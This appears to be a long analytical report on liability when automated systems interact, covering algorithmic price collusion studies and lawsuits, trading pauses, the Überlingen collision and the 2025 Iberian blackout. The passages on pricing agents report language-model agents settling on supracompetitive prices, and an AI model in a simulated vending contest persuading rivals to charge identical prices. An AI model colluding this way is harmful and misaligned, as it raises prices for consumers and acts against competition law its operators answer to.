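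An example with two petrol stations on the same road shows why prices can rise without an agreement. Both stations pay €1.50 a liter for fuel. Drivers buy 10,000 liters a day at €1.60 or 9,000 at €1.70, and they all go to the cheaper station if the prices differ.

| Station A's price | Station B's price | A's daily profit | B's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1.60 | €1.60 | €500 | €500 |
| €1.70 | €1.70 | €900 | €900 |
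| €1.60 | €1.70 | €1,000 | €0 |

If both charge €1.70, A can gain €100 a day by undercutting, but only until B responds. If B matches the cut within an hour, A gains about €4 and then earns €500 a day instead of €900. A and B therefore both have good reason to leave their prices alone. Economists call this tacit collusion. Pricing software makes it easier by shortening the time in which an undercutter can profit.

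The US Supreme Court held in 1954 that parallel behavior alone does not violate the Sherman Act. In 1962 the American lawyer Donald Turner asked what a court could order firms with parallel prices to do. It would have to tell each firm to set its price as if it did not know that its rivals would react, and Turner thought it made little sense to demand irrational behavior. In 1993 the European Court of Justice held, in a case about wood pulp, that parallel prices prove coordination only if there is no other plausible explanation.

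People who agree to fix prices are responsible for doing so even if software sets the prices. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty to price fixing after he and other sellers had agreed on prices and used pricing programs to carry out the agreement. The two booksellers whose programs drove a textbook's price into the millions had no such agreement, so the interaction between their programs was not price fixing.

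A 2016 European case dealt more closely with what firms know when a system acts for them. The administrator of Eturas, a Lithuanian travel booking system, sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on online discounts, then built the cap into the software. The Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have joined in capping discounts unless they had publicly distanced themselves from it, reported it or otherwise rebutted the presumption. The fact that the message was sent did not by itself prove that an agency had read it. If an AI agent had received the message, a court would have to decide whether the agency therefore knew of it.

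### Do pricing programs learn to collude?

Emilio Calvano and three fellow economists published the best-known simulation in 2020. They put two pricing programs in a simulated market and had them learn by Q-learning. Each program kept a table estimating the long-term profit from each price in each situation, and updated it after every round. The programs could choose among fifteen prices and remember only the previous round. They had no instructions to cooperate and could communicate only through their prices.

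The economists measured the result as a profit gain:

gain = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0 means full competition, and 1 means the sellers do as well as a monopolist. The average gain was between 0.7 and 0.9 across a range of learning speeds and rates of experimentation. It was still 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

The economists tested whether prices were high because the programs had failed to learn how to compete. They forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and the two then returned to their earlier prices over several rounds. The programs had learned to keep prices high by punishing undercutting, as the petrol stations do.

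The programs typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to collude. At one price change a minute, 500,000 rounds would last almost a year, during which costs and competitors would change. The sellers also used the same kind of program in a very simple market. The simulation shows that programs can collude without being instructed to, but it is weak evidence of how common such collusion is.

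A 2024 study by Stephanie Assad and colleagues examined how pricing software affected prices at German petrol stations. Stations there must report every price change to a public database, and pricing software became widely available in 2017. No list showed which stations used the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from abrupt changes in behavior, such as how often a station changed prices or how quickly it responded to rivals. A station might buy software because its local market is changing. To separate the software's effect on prices from the market's, the researchers used adoption by the rest of the station's brand to predict whether it would adopt.

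Profit margins rose at stations with local competitors but not at those without any. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if all of them had adopted the software. An early version of the study, from 2020, estimated an increase of 9 percent for stations with competitors, and 28 percent in two-station markets where both had adopted it. The increase began about a year after adoption, which is consistent with the programs needing time to learn. Better demand forecasts would not easily explain the pattern, because they should have helped a lone station too. But the researchers inferred which stations had the software and could not inspect it, so they could not tell whether it had learned to punish undercutting or just matched prices faster.

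Language models don't need such long training. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put agents based on GPT-4 into a market like Calvano's for 300 rounds. Each agent saw recent prices, sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The instructions set long-term profit as the goal and did not mention collusion, yet prices settled above the competitive level. Prices were lower when the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Under the version that led to higher prices, the agents' notes more often expressed concern about starting a price war. An operator could have chosen either version without suspecting that it would affect competition.

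Later tests give reasons to expect both more and less collusion. Jussi Keppo and colleagues reported in 2026 that agents using the same open model charged 22 percent above the competitive price, but only 10 percent if one agent was less patient and 7 percent if one had less data. Adding competitors also weakened the effect. Agents in real markets differ in many such ways, so tests with identical agents probably exaggerate the danger of collusion.

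Other researchers let agents talk to one another. Kushal Agrawal and colleagues found in 2025 that sellers in simulated auctions colluded more when they could exchange messages. In February 2026 the testing company Andon Labs described a simulated contest between vending-machine businesses in which Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance, persuaded its three competitors to charge the same prices. Those messages would look like an ordinary price-fixing agreement if people had sent them. A court would have to decide whether the owners had made an agreement that none of them knew about. Article 7 of the model law would attribute the messages to the owners for contract purposes, but it does not determine who has broken competition law.

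### Hotels that bought the same software

American courts have mostly considered an easier situation, in which competitors use one company's software. In one case, guests of Las Vegas hotels sued several hotel companies and Cendyn, which supplied a program that recommended room prices. According to Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Rejects Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims* (2025), the guests claimed that the hotels had conspired with one another to follow the program's recommendations, and that each hotel's separate license with Cendyn restrained trade.

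The trial court dismissed both. The guests dropped the conspiracy theory on appeal, according to Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing First Appellate Decision Settlement and New Legislation Part 2*, so the appeal concerned only the licenses. In August 2025 a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel unanimously upheld the dismissal in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*. The judges found nothing in the licenses that restrained competition between hotels, each of which could still choose its own prices. They contrasted the licenses with an agreement among the hotels to abide by someone else's price recommendations, which would "undoubtedly" be illegal.

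Skadden's *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants* calls the Ninth Circuit's ruling the first appellate decision on pricing software. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* (2025) criticizes the judges for requiring a causal link between the licenses and a restraint on trade. The institute says the software used the hotels' private pricing information to raise prices and leave more rooms empty. The trial judge, however, had ruled that the plaintiffs did not adequately allege that the program pooled the hotels' confidential data and used one hotel's data to advise another.

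The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 20 April 2026. Companies in many industries face dozens of similar lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026). The Ninth Circuit's decision binds only federal courts in the western states. Baker McKenzie's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Limits of Antitrust Liability for Algorithmic Pricing Tools* notes that the Justice Department takes a stricter view of pricing software.

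### Landlords who shared data

In August 2024, the Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents, and later added large landlords as defendants. They alleged that landlords gave RealPage private data about their rents and occupancy, knowing that RealPage would use it to advise their competitors. That exchange gave the government something close to an agreement, which the hotel guests did not have.

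RealPage agreed to a proposed settlement in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. Its software would no longer use competitors' private data when recommending a rent, and RealPage could train its models only on private data at least a year old. It would also remove or redesign features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents. Greystar, the largest American landlord, had already settled, making promises about competitors' private data and meetings that RealPage hosts, according to Mondaq.

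Renters had brought a separate class action in Tennessee, where a judge allowed most of it to proceed in 2023. More than two dozen defendants agreed in 2025 to pay over $141 million in total. Because of the settlements, the courts did not have to decide whether the landlords had conspired. Other cases involving RealPage were still pending in spring 2026, according to Reinhart's *From the Strip to SCOTUS* (2026).

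These settlements deal with shared data, the easiest part of the problem to identify. The programs in Calvano's simulation shared only prices that any competitor could observe. A landlord could comply with every term of these settlements and still use an agent that had learned not to undercut competitors.

### California and New York

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers any pricing method that relies on competitors' data and that two or more people use. It forbids using or distributing such a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also forbids coercing anyone into adopting the price the algorithm recommends.

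The first prohibition adds little, because it still requires a conspiracy. A change in procedure may matter more, because a plaintiff suing under California's competition statute no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. More plaintiffs should therefore be able to obtain defendants' documents and code, but they must still prove an agreement at trial.

New York's law, in force since 15 December 2025, is narrower but stricter. It covers only residential rents, and only software that collects information from two or more landlords, analyzes it and recommends rents or other terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on such recommendations counts as having agreed not to compete. A court therefore has to find out what each landlord knew about the software, but not what the landlords said to one another. RealPage challenged the law in federal court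 in November 2025, arguing that it restricts free speech.

Neither statute would clearly apply to two sellers whose separately built agents learned to keep prices high, since both laws focus on tools that competitors share.

### Auditing the program instead of looking for an agreement

The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should prohibit certain pricing algorithms outright. Courts look for communication between managers, he argued, because they can't observe managers' strategies. But an investigator can test a program's strategy by feeding it a rival's price cut and checking whether it responds with a punishment.

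In 2024, Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang suggested a test that uses only a seller's records. It measures regret, which is how much more the seller would have earned by charging better prices while its rivals' prices stayed the same. A program that competes independently should learn to price with little regret, while a colluding program's regret remains high because it keeps passing up the chance to undercut.

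Station A would fail the audit because it earned €900 a day at €1.70 but could have earned €1,000 at €1.60 if B's price had stayed at €1.70. But B's price would not have stayed there. If B always matches within an hour, A would have earned only about €500 a day by cutting its price. The audit would therefore penalize A for correctly predicting its competitor's response, which is Turner's objection.

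Supporters can answer that Turner was writing about people. Nobody can order a manager to forget how a competitor will react, but a firm can choose a program that ignores retaliation and still adjusts to costs and demand. An order to do so would be clear, and a regulator could check compliance. This answers the complaint that the rule is impossible to follow, but not the complaint that it would be unfair to a firm that acted alone. A regulator would therefore have a stronger case for an advance ban on programs that account for retaliation than for punishing firms that had already used them.

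Such an audit could also miss some high prices. Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved in 2024 that prices can rise above the competitive level without any threat of punishment. This can happen when one seller uses a standard learning program with low regret and its competitor then chooses the most profitable response to that program. The first seller would pass Hartline's test even though its customers paid more than the competitive price.

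Agents based on language models would be harder to audit because, as Fish and her colleagues found, small changes in their instructions can change the prices they set. An audit certificate would have to specify the model version and the instructions, and a change in competitors could still make it unreliable. But an audit would give the operator information that it might otherwise have avoided. An operator that kept an agent running after a failed audit could no longer claim ignorance of what the agent was doing, and that could be enough to make its conduct reckless under a law like New York's.

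## The responsibility of those who design and run a shared system

An audit of a pricing program tests a choice made by the firm that runs it, but the firm did not choose how its market matches orders, how quickly rivals see its prices or when trading stops. A system operator, such as an exchange or a grid company, decides those things under rules that a regulator wrote or approved. If every participant follows the rules and harm still results, the rules may be at fault. Operators and regulators have often rewritten the rules after a disaster, but victims have rarely been able to get compensation from them.

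### Trading pauses and price bands

The penny trades of 6 May 2010 followed from a badly drafted duty to quote prices, which market makers could meet with stub quotes.

In February 2011 the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee on Emerging Regulatory Issues urged regulators to set rules in advance instead of sorting out the damage afterward. The committee warned that when fast programs do most of the trading, the order book can empty even on an ordinary day, because traders can cancel orders instantly. Traders also withdraw when they are uncertain, and the committee thought this problem was worse because they had no clear stopping points and did not know which trades the exchanges would cancel. Publishing the stopping points and the rules for canceling trades in advance gives firms less reason to switch off their programs.

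The committee objected that firms acting as market makers profit in good times but have no obligations in bad times. It doubted that requiring them to keep trading would work, because market makers with such a duty had been of limited help in extreme conditions. Instead, it suggested paying traders more for standing orders when markets are turbulent, and charging firms that cancel an unusually large share of their orders. The charge would have to apply on every exchange, because no single exchange could practically impose it in such a fragmented market. An operator acting alone therefore cannot fix some faults in a shared market.

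The SEC and the exchanges had already made two changes. One, from December 2010, required a market maker in a large company's shares to quote within 8 percent of the best price for most of the day. If the best bid was $40, the market maker had to bid at least $36.80. It could still bid for as few as 100 shares and lower its bid as the best bid fell, so the rule prevented quotes far from the market price but did not guarantee that sellers would find enough buyers.

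The other change, which began in June 2010, was a pause in trading single stocks. If a share's price moved 10 percent or more within five minutes, every exchange stopped trading it for at least five minutes, and the exchange that listed it then held an auction to set a new price. The committee supported the pause but noted that one mistaken trade could trigger it, and that this trade still went through, however extreme its price. It also noted that trading stayed halted for the full five minutes even if buyers returned after ten seconds.

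The committee therefore recommended adding price bands, which exchanges introduced in April 2013. The bands prevent trades outside a set distance from the average price of the past five minutes. The distance is 5 percent for most large companies and wider near the opening and closing of the market.

Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $40, so they can trade only between $38 and $42. Someone tries to sell 50,000 shares at any price, but buyers want only 20,000 at $38 or more. Those 20,000 sell, and the other 30,000 stay on offer at $38. If buyers take them all within 15 seconds, trading continues. Otherwise the listing exchange pauses the stock for five minutes. Under the 2010 rule, some of the remaining shares would have sold below $38 before any pause began.

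The bands move with the average. If the average drops to $38.40, the new limits are $36.48 and $40.32, so a share can still lose half its value in steps. This is deliberate, because a price may be falling for a good reason.

The committee also suggested basing the older market-wide pauses on the S&P 500 and making them shorter. Regulators adopted both ideas, and the new pauses stopped all share trading for 15 minutes on each of four days in March 2020. The committee has been inactive since 2014, according to the CFTC, although it was one of the few bodies responsible for looking at shares and futures together.

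### 24 August 2015

The bands were first severely tested on 24 August 2015, when American shares opened sharply lower after Chinese shares fell. SEC staff later counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and trade like shares.

The S&P 500 fund SPY fell at most about 8 percent below its previous close, while the iShares Core S&P 500 fund, which holds the same 500 companies, briefly fell 26 percent. Arbitrageurs normally close such gaps, but that morning many of the shares the funds held had not opened or were paused. Arbitrageurs could not value a fund reliably or protect themselves after buying it, so many stayed away.

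The pauses also slowed the recovery. When a fund reopened at a very low price, its new band was centered on that price, so the fund soon reached the upper limit and paused again as buyers returned. Each band worked as its designers intended for one security, but in combination the bands caused prices that should have moved together to diverge. A safeguard copied across thousands of securities can cause emergent harm, just as a trading program can.

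The price bands still prevented trades at a penny, and going back to the rules of 2010 would not have made sense. In 2017 the exchanges changed how they reopen securities after a pause. Investors who had sold a sound fund at three quarters of its value had no one obvious to sue, because the other traders had followed the rules that the exchanges and the SEC had written.

### Why it is hard to sue an exchange

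American stock exchanges are businesses that also police their members under a 1934 statute. Courts give them absolute immunity from private lawsuits when they act as regulators, because a government agency doing the same job would have it. In *DL Capital v. Nasdaq* (2005), Nasdaq cancelled trades in a share after its price plunged, and an investment firm sued, claiming Nasdaq had announced the decision too late. The federal appeals court in New York held that Nasdaq was immune even though the firm alleged fraud.

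The same court limited that immunity in *City of Providence v. Bats* (2017). Providence and other investors accused several exchanges of favoring high-frequency traders by selling them faster data, space beside the exchanges' computers and special order types. The trial judge had held the exchanges immune for the data and the order types. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that an exchange is not regulating anyone when it sells services to traders, and let the fraud claim go ahead. In 2022 the trial judge ended the case because the investors could not prove that the services had harmed them.

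A case about Facebook's first day of trading in 2012 more closely resembled ordinary carelessness. Nasdaq's software got stuck in a loop and left investors unsure whether their orders had gone through. A federal judge allowed claims about the software's design and testing to proceed but held Nasdaq immune for its decision not to stop trading. Nasdaq settled with investors for $26.5 million.

If other courts follow these cases, an exchange is more exposed to liability for a software bug than for a poor safety rule. The pauses of 2015 and the old quoting duty look like regulation, so immunity would probably cover them. Futures exchanges such as CME come under a different statute, which lets a trader sue over an exchange's failure to enforce its rules only if the exchange acted in bad faith. A trader harmed by a bad rule that the exchange enforced faithfully therefore has no claim under it.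 Traders cannot sue the SEC for a poor safety rule either, because the law that allows negligence claims against the federal government excludes discretionary policy decisions.

The reason for this protection is that an official who decides whether to halt a falling market will upset somebody either way, and the threat of lawsuits from one side could distort the decision. But that reason applies better to a decision made in seconds than to a rule drafted over months.

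### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Skyguide, a Swiss company, controlled that airspace from Zurich. Its controller noticed the danger 43 seconds before the planes would collide and told the Tupolev to descend.

Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems on both planes intervened. These systems exchange signals and choose opposite maneuvers without involving the controller. They instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. The Tupolev's crew had already begun descending on the controller's instruction. The controller, who could not see the systems' commands on his screen, repeated his instruction, and the crew kept descending. The planes collided at about 34,900 feet, killing all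 71 people on board, many of them children.

| | Boeing obeys its system and descends | Boeing stays level |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev obeys the controller and descends** | Collision | Planes pass about 1,100 feet apart |
| **Tupolev obeys its system and climbs** | Planes pass safely | Planes pass safely |

Only one of the four combinations was fatal. The controller's late instruction would have prevented the collision on its own, and so would the collision-avoidance systems.

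The German accident investigators published their report in May 2004. They listed as immediate causes the controller's failure to notice the conflict in time and the Tupolev crew's decision to descend against their collision-avoidance system's command. They also identified causes in the design of the overall arrangement. The international rules on collision-avoidance systems were incomplete and partly contradictory, and so were the manuals that airlines and manufacturers had based on them. According to the Tupolev's operating manual, correctly following controllers' instructions was one of the most important means of avoiding a collision, and the automatic system was an additional aid. The crew could therefore have thought they were following their own rules.

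The rule-makers had also received a warning. In January 2001, two Japanese airliners nearly collided after one crew followed a controller and the other followed its collision-avoidance system, and the sudden maneuver injured dozens of people. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets the rules, changed them only in November 2003, after Überlingen. Pilots must now follow the automatic command even if a controller contradicts it. Giving priority to either the controller or the system would have been safer than leaving crews to choose, because the danger came from two crews choosing differently.

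### Who answered for the collision

The investigators also criticized Skyguide's management, which for years had tolerated one of the two night controllers resting while the other worked alone. On the night of the collision, the main telephone lines and a visual warning of conflicts were switched off for maintenance, so controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not get through.

The controller on duty never faced trial. A man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed him in February 2004. In September 2007 a Swiss court convicted four other Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted four more. Three managers received suspended one-year prison sentences, and the fourth employee received a fine. The court placed criminal responsibility on people who had organized the night shift and the maintenance, much as Thompson recommends holding those with power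 over an organization's structure responsible. It could not hold anyone responsible for the contradiction in the international rules, because ICAO, which wrote them, has legal immunity and no individual there had decided to leave the contradiction in place.

The Tupolev's owner, Bashkirian Airlines, sued Germany. In July 2006 a court in Konstanz held the German state liable for Skyguide's mistakes. The court reasoned that air traffic control was a public task that Germany had never validly transferred to the Swiss company. The government appealed, then settled in 2013, so no higher court confirmed the ruling.

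In both the German and American approaches, a company was doing the state's work, but the results were opposite. In the United States, this protects the exchange, and the victim gets nothing from it or from the government. In Konstanz, it allowed the victim to claim against the state, which could pay. The German approach compensates people without deterring careful regulation quite so much, since no official or company has to fear personal liability, but taxpayers bear the cost.

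Spanish courts ordered two American makers of the collision-avoidance equipment to compensate some of the families after finding the product defective. Spain's Supreme Court decided the case in 2015.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) calls the blackout Europe's most severe in over twenty years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

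Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded power lines raise the local voltage and equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers it, so a grid needs enough of that equipment in the right places. When a plant that was absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises for everyone nearby.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* follows the panel's account of the last minutes. Operators in Spain and France had calmed two earlier oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. From 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada shut off to avoid damage, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation. Plants near Badajoz supplying 727 megawatts disconnected at 12:33:16, and another 928 megawatts was lost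 within the next two seconds. Each loss raised the voltage and triggered the next, just as each resale had sped up the mutual fund's selling in 2010. The protective devices were meant to protect their owners' equipment, and they resemble the pauses trading firms had programmed into their own systems.

The grid's shunt reactors could have absorbed more reactive power, but only about 58 percent of their capacity was connected. Staff had disconnected some of the reactors minutes earlier, when the oscillations made the voltage dip. They had to switch the reactors by hand and did not have time to reconnect them.

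### Which plants kept to the rules

The panel found some breaches of the rules and some rules that were dangerous to follow. The grid-engineering publication Digital Substation reports that at least ten of the disconnections did not meet the applicable requirements.

| Participant | What the rules required | What the panel found |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable plants | Reactive power in a fixed proportion to output | Plants running this way made voltage swings worse |
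| Large conventional plants | Reactive power at the reference value at least 75 percent of the time | Several fell short, but the rules set no speed of response and no financial penalty |
| Plants with overvoltage protection | Stay connected up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on the plant's age | Some disconnected too early or without the expected delay |
| Grid operator | Keep the main network at or below 435 kilovolts | Little or no margin before plants could disconnect |

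The renewable plants show how following the rules could do harm. Suppose a group of plants absorbed one unit of reactive power for every five units of power they generated. When the group cut its output by 500 megawatts, it would also have absorbed 100 fewer units of reactive power, just as the voltage was rising. A plant that responded to voltage would have absorbed more as the voltage rose.

The limits in the last two rows of the table leave little or no margin between them. Spain's grid code, which dates from 1998, let the main network reach 435 kilovolts, while some plants had to stay connected only up to that voltage. The operator could therefore run the grid at a voltage where those plants were free to disconnect, without anyone breaking a rule. With the 420-kilovolt ceiling that applies in most of Europe, the margin would have been 15 or 20 kilovolts instead of zero or five. The panel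 recommended that Spain adopt that ceiling.

The emergency plans in Spain and Portugal automatically cut off customers as intended, but they were designed for too little generation and could not stop a cascade caused by high voltage. The official scale for classifying incidents also did not count the high voltage in Spain as a violation. A passage reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL* (2026) notes that the voltage was more than 10 percent too high for 16 seconds, and the scale counts a violation only after 30.

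The panel did not attribute the cascade to any one cause. Its simulations indicate that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented it. This finding supports both sides of the dispute that followed, because the grid operator could have scheduled more plants to provide that capacity, and the plants already running could have provided more of the capacity required of them.

### The grid operator against the generators

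Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's grid, published its own report in June 2025 and blamed plants that had not controlled voltage as required or had disconnected improperly. A government report the same week also criticized Red Eléctrica. A plant scheduled to help control voltage had become unavailable the evening before the blackout, and the operator had not replaced it.

The large electricity companies hold Red Eléctrica responsible. Their association's president, Marina Serrano, complained that on the day of the blackout it had run the grid with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, the conventional kind that helps steady the voltage, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026). She added that it had ignored repeated signs of weakness. A speaker in Spain's lower house of parliament, the Congreso de los Diputados, said that several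 firms, including Iberdrola, had warned the operator of abnormal voltages before the blackout. Another presentation to the Congreso gave figures showing that disconnections of plants and customers had multiplied by 4.5 between 2021 and 2023. Such warnings make it hard for Red Eléctrica to call the danger unforeseeable, and just as hard for a generating company that had seen its own plants disconnect and had not changed their settings.

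Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC, has its own stake in the question because it approves the rule on voltage control. Congreso de los Diputados (2026) records the CNMC's president, Cani Fernández, saying in April 2026 that the rules in force were sufficient to manage the system. But by her account, a new rule took five years to approve. The CNMC first asked Red Eléctrica for a proposal in June 2020. Generators replied in 2021 that they lacked the capabilities Red Eléctrica wanted, a pilot project followed, and the CNMC approved the new rule in June 2025, two months after the blackout.

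Her claim may be right in that Red Eléctrica could have kept the grid stable under the old rule by scheduling enough plants. But a rule that works only if the operator compensates for its gaps every day is a weak safeguard, and the European panel concluded that regulation had to adapt. The CNMC's *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026) concedes that several public bodies share the rule-making and that in some areas it is unclear who can change a rule. It also warns that very detailed rules can become an excuse for not fully meeting the broader duties in Spain's electricity law, so on that view a generator could break that law even while following every technical instruction.

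Boundaries between companies are also unclear in places. Several producers often share a line to the grid, and CNMC (2026) called for a clearer division in such cases.

### The proceedings in late 2026

On 17 April 2026 the CNMC announced penalty proceedings against Red Eléctrica and 19 other proceedings concerning power plants, according to Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026). It added more proceedings a week later. CNMC (2026) stressed that the alleged breaches did not in themselves mean that the companies had caused the blackout, and some of the breaches concerned other days. As in the cases against Knight and Citigroup, the regulator can fine a company for its own breach without determining its share of the harm.

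By October the CNMC expected to close about fifty cases in March 2027, leaving Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). In early December it was preparing the first proposed fines, which are for minor infringements. Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026) puts the maximum fine for these at €600,000, just over one cent for each of the 50 million people who lost power. Only three cases allege very serious infringements, including one against Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia, and one against Iberdrola, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026).

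The regulator also examined how the power came back and called the recovery swift and effective, González (2026) reports in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*. But some of the plants in the emergency plan were not available when Red Eléctrica needed them, and nobody had ever tested the whole process.

In October the European Commission began proceedings against Spain for failing to update its plan for responding to blackouts, which was due in January, according to RTVE's *Bruselas abre expediente a España por no actualizar su plan de respuesta* (2026). The proceedings make the government answer for its rules to the Commission, but not to the people who lost power.

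### Finding causes without assigning blame

The European panel stated that its report was not intended to allocate liability and left that to national authorities. Aviation accident investigations have long worked this way. Under the international convention that governs them, their only purpose is to prevent further accidents.

One reason is that people who expect punishment have a motive to keep quiet. Another is that investigators who don't need to find a breach can give full weight to causes that were nobody's fault. The fact that a solar plant obeyed a bad rule would be of little use to a lawyer suing the plant over the blackout, but it may be the most useful fact in the report to an engineer.

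In 2001 Denmark passed a law that protected air traffic controllers from punishment for mistakes they reported, and reports rose from about fifteen a year to more than 900. The same law made reporting compulsory, so immunity may not explain the whole increase. But the increase is too large to reflect a change in how safely controllers worked, so most of these events must previously have gone unrecorded.

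A panel's promise not to assign blame is less persuasive to companies when someone else is about to blame them. Portugal and France supplied their data on time, but the panel had significant difficulty getting good data from several Spanish distributors and generating companies, according to Modern Power Systems. These companies had reason to be careful. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists three CNMC officials and an expert from Red Eléctrica among the panel's members, although experts from unaffected grids led the work. Fernández told parliament that taking part in the panel had complemented the CNMC's own investigations, which led to the penalty cases. A generator that gave the panel a damaging record was in effect showing it to the CNMC, its regulator, and to Red Eléctrica, its main opponent. The panel has since recommended a permanent system for sharing data, so that future investigators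 do not have to negotiate access after each accident.

Courts also use investigators' reports. American law bars the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions from lawsuits for damages, but courts admit its investigators' factual reports, and each side can hire an expert to draw conclusions from the same facts. English courts admit more. In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), about a fatal crash in a vintage biplane, the Court of Appeal allowed the claimants to use the whole accident report, including its opinions, and left the judge to decide how much weight to give it. Financial investigations have no comparable protection, and Sarao's settlement with the CFTC cited the staffs' preliminary report on the flash crash.

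Witnesses' statements to investigators are usually better protected than the investigators' report. After a jet crashed at the Shoreham air show in 2015 and killed eleven people, the police asked for the investigators' material. The High Court released film from the cockpit but refused to hand over the pilot's statements in interviews, which, unlike the film, depended on his willingness to talk.

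An automated agent's log is more like the film, because fear of punishment cannot change what the program has already recorded. That fear can still affect whether the operator volunteers the log and how much the operator chooses to record.

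## How losses are divided when no one is clearly at fault

If nobody has to pay for a harm, the victim bears the loss. Most people who sold shares cheaply during the flash crash of 6 May 2010 bore their own losses. Leaving the loss with the victim requires no evidence, and it encourages people to insure themselves or stay out of risky markets. But it gives the firms whose programs interacted no reason to change anything. Exchanges, courts and legislatures have other ways to divide losses, some of which do not depend on fault.

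### Cancelling trades

In *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, her Senate testimony as chair of the SEC, Schapiro (2010) said that the stock exchanges agreed on the 60 percent threshold for cancelling trades only as the market closed on 6 May. They measured it from each security's last trade at or before 2:40 p.m. About 70 percent of the securities that had fallen that far were exchange-traded funds.

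Suppose a share traded at $40 just before 2:40 and was back at $40 by the close. At the worst moment, Ann sold 1,000 shares at $16.40, which is 59 percent below $40, and Ben sold 1,000 at $15.60, which is 61 percent below. The exchange cancelled Ben's sale, so he got back shares worth $40,000 and lost nothing. Ann's sale stood, and she lost $23,600, although she had behaved the same way as Ben and their prices differed by 80 cents.

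Ben's buyer could easily end up worse off than if she had stayed out of the market. Say she resold the shares a minute later at $20, for a profit of $4,400. The resale was only 50 percent below the reference price, so it stood. Once the exchange cancelled her purchase, she had sold 1,000 shares that she didn't own and had to replace them at $40, for a loss of $20,000. If she thought the chance of cancellation was more than 18 percent, she should have expected to lose money on average by buying from Ben. Nobody knew during the crash what price cutoff the exchanges would use to cancel trades, so a cautious firm had good reason not to buy, and that left sellers with even fewer buyers.

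In September 2010 the SEC approved thresholds for canceling trades that traders could know in advance. In an event involving more than 20 stocks, exchanges would cancel trades at least 30 percent away from the reference price. Under this rule, Ben's buyer would have known that a purchase above $28 would not be canceled. A known threshold still treats people just above and just below it very differently. Cancellation also still protects sellers who leave orders to sell at any price, at the expense of their buyers.

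Cancelling trades is harder to justify when the price was not an obvious mistake. In March 2022, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026), nickel prices on the London Metal Exchange rose so fast that they threatened to exhaust the money set aside to cover traders' defaults. The exchange cancelled all nickel trades made on 8 March, worth about $12 billion. Two firms that had sold at high prices, Elliott and Jane Street, sued for their lost profits, and the English courts rejected their claims in 2023 and 2024.

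An exchange can cancel a trade with no evidence beyond its price and time. It can't cancel a collision or a blackout.

### Taking the winners' profits

Crypto exchanges decide in advance whose money will cover a shortfall. Most crypto derivatives trading is in perpetual futures, contracts that track a coin's price and never expire. Traders on one side gain what those on the other lose. Someone who deposits $1,000 can hold a $10,000 position, so a 10 percent fall in price uses up the whole deposit. The exchange's program tries to close ("liquidate") the position before then, when the price has fallen about 9 percent.

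Chitra (2025), in *Autodeleveraging*, considers a price that falls 12 percent in a single jump. A trader who bet $10,000 on a rise, with a $1,000 deposit, has lost $1,200, so the exchange owes the winners $200 more than it has collected. An insurance fund covers such gaps until it runs out. The exchange then uses auto-deleveraging, closing a winner's position at the price where the loser's deposit ran out. A trader who bet $10,000 on a fall would be paid for a 10 percent drop, receiving a profit of $1,000 instead of $1,200. That trader keeps the deposit and most of the profit but gives up $200 to cover the loser's debt.

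The exchange also needs a rule for choosing which winners to take money from. Well over 95 percent of trading volume is on exchanges that rank winners by percentage profit multiplied by leverage, which is the size of a position relative to its deposit. The exchange takes from the top of the list until it has enough. Suppose it needs $200, and Dana has a profit of $300 with high leverage while Eli has $700 with low leverage. Dana would lose $200 and Eli nothing. A few exchanges instead take the same percentage of each winner's profit, so Dana would lose $60 and Eli $140.

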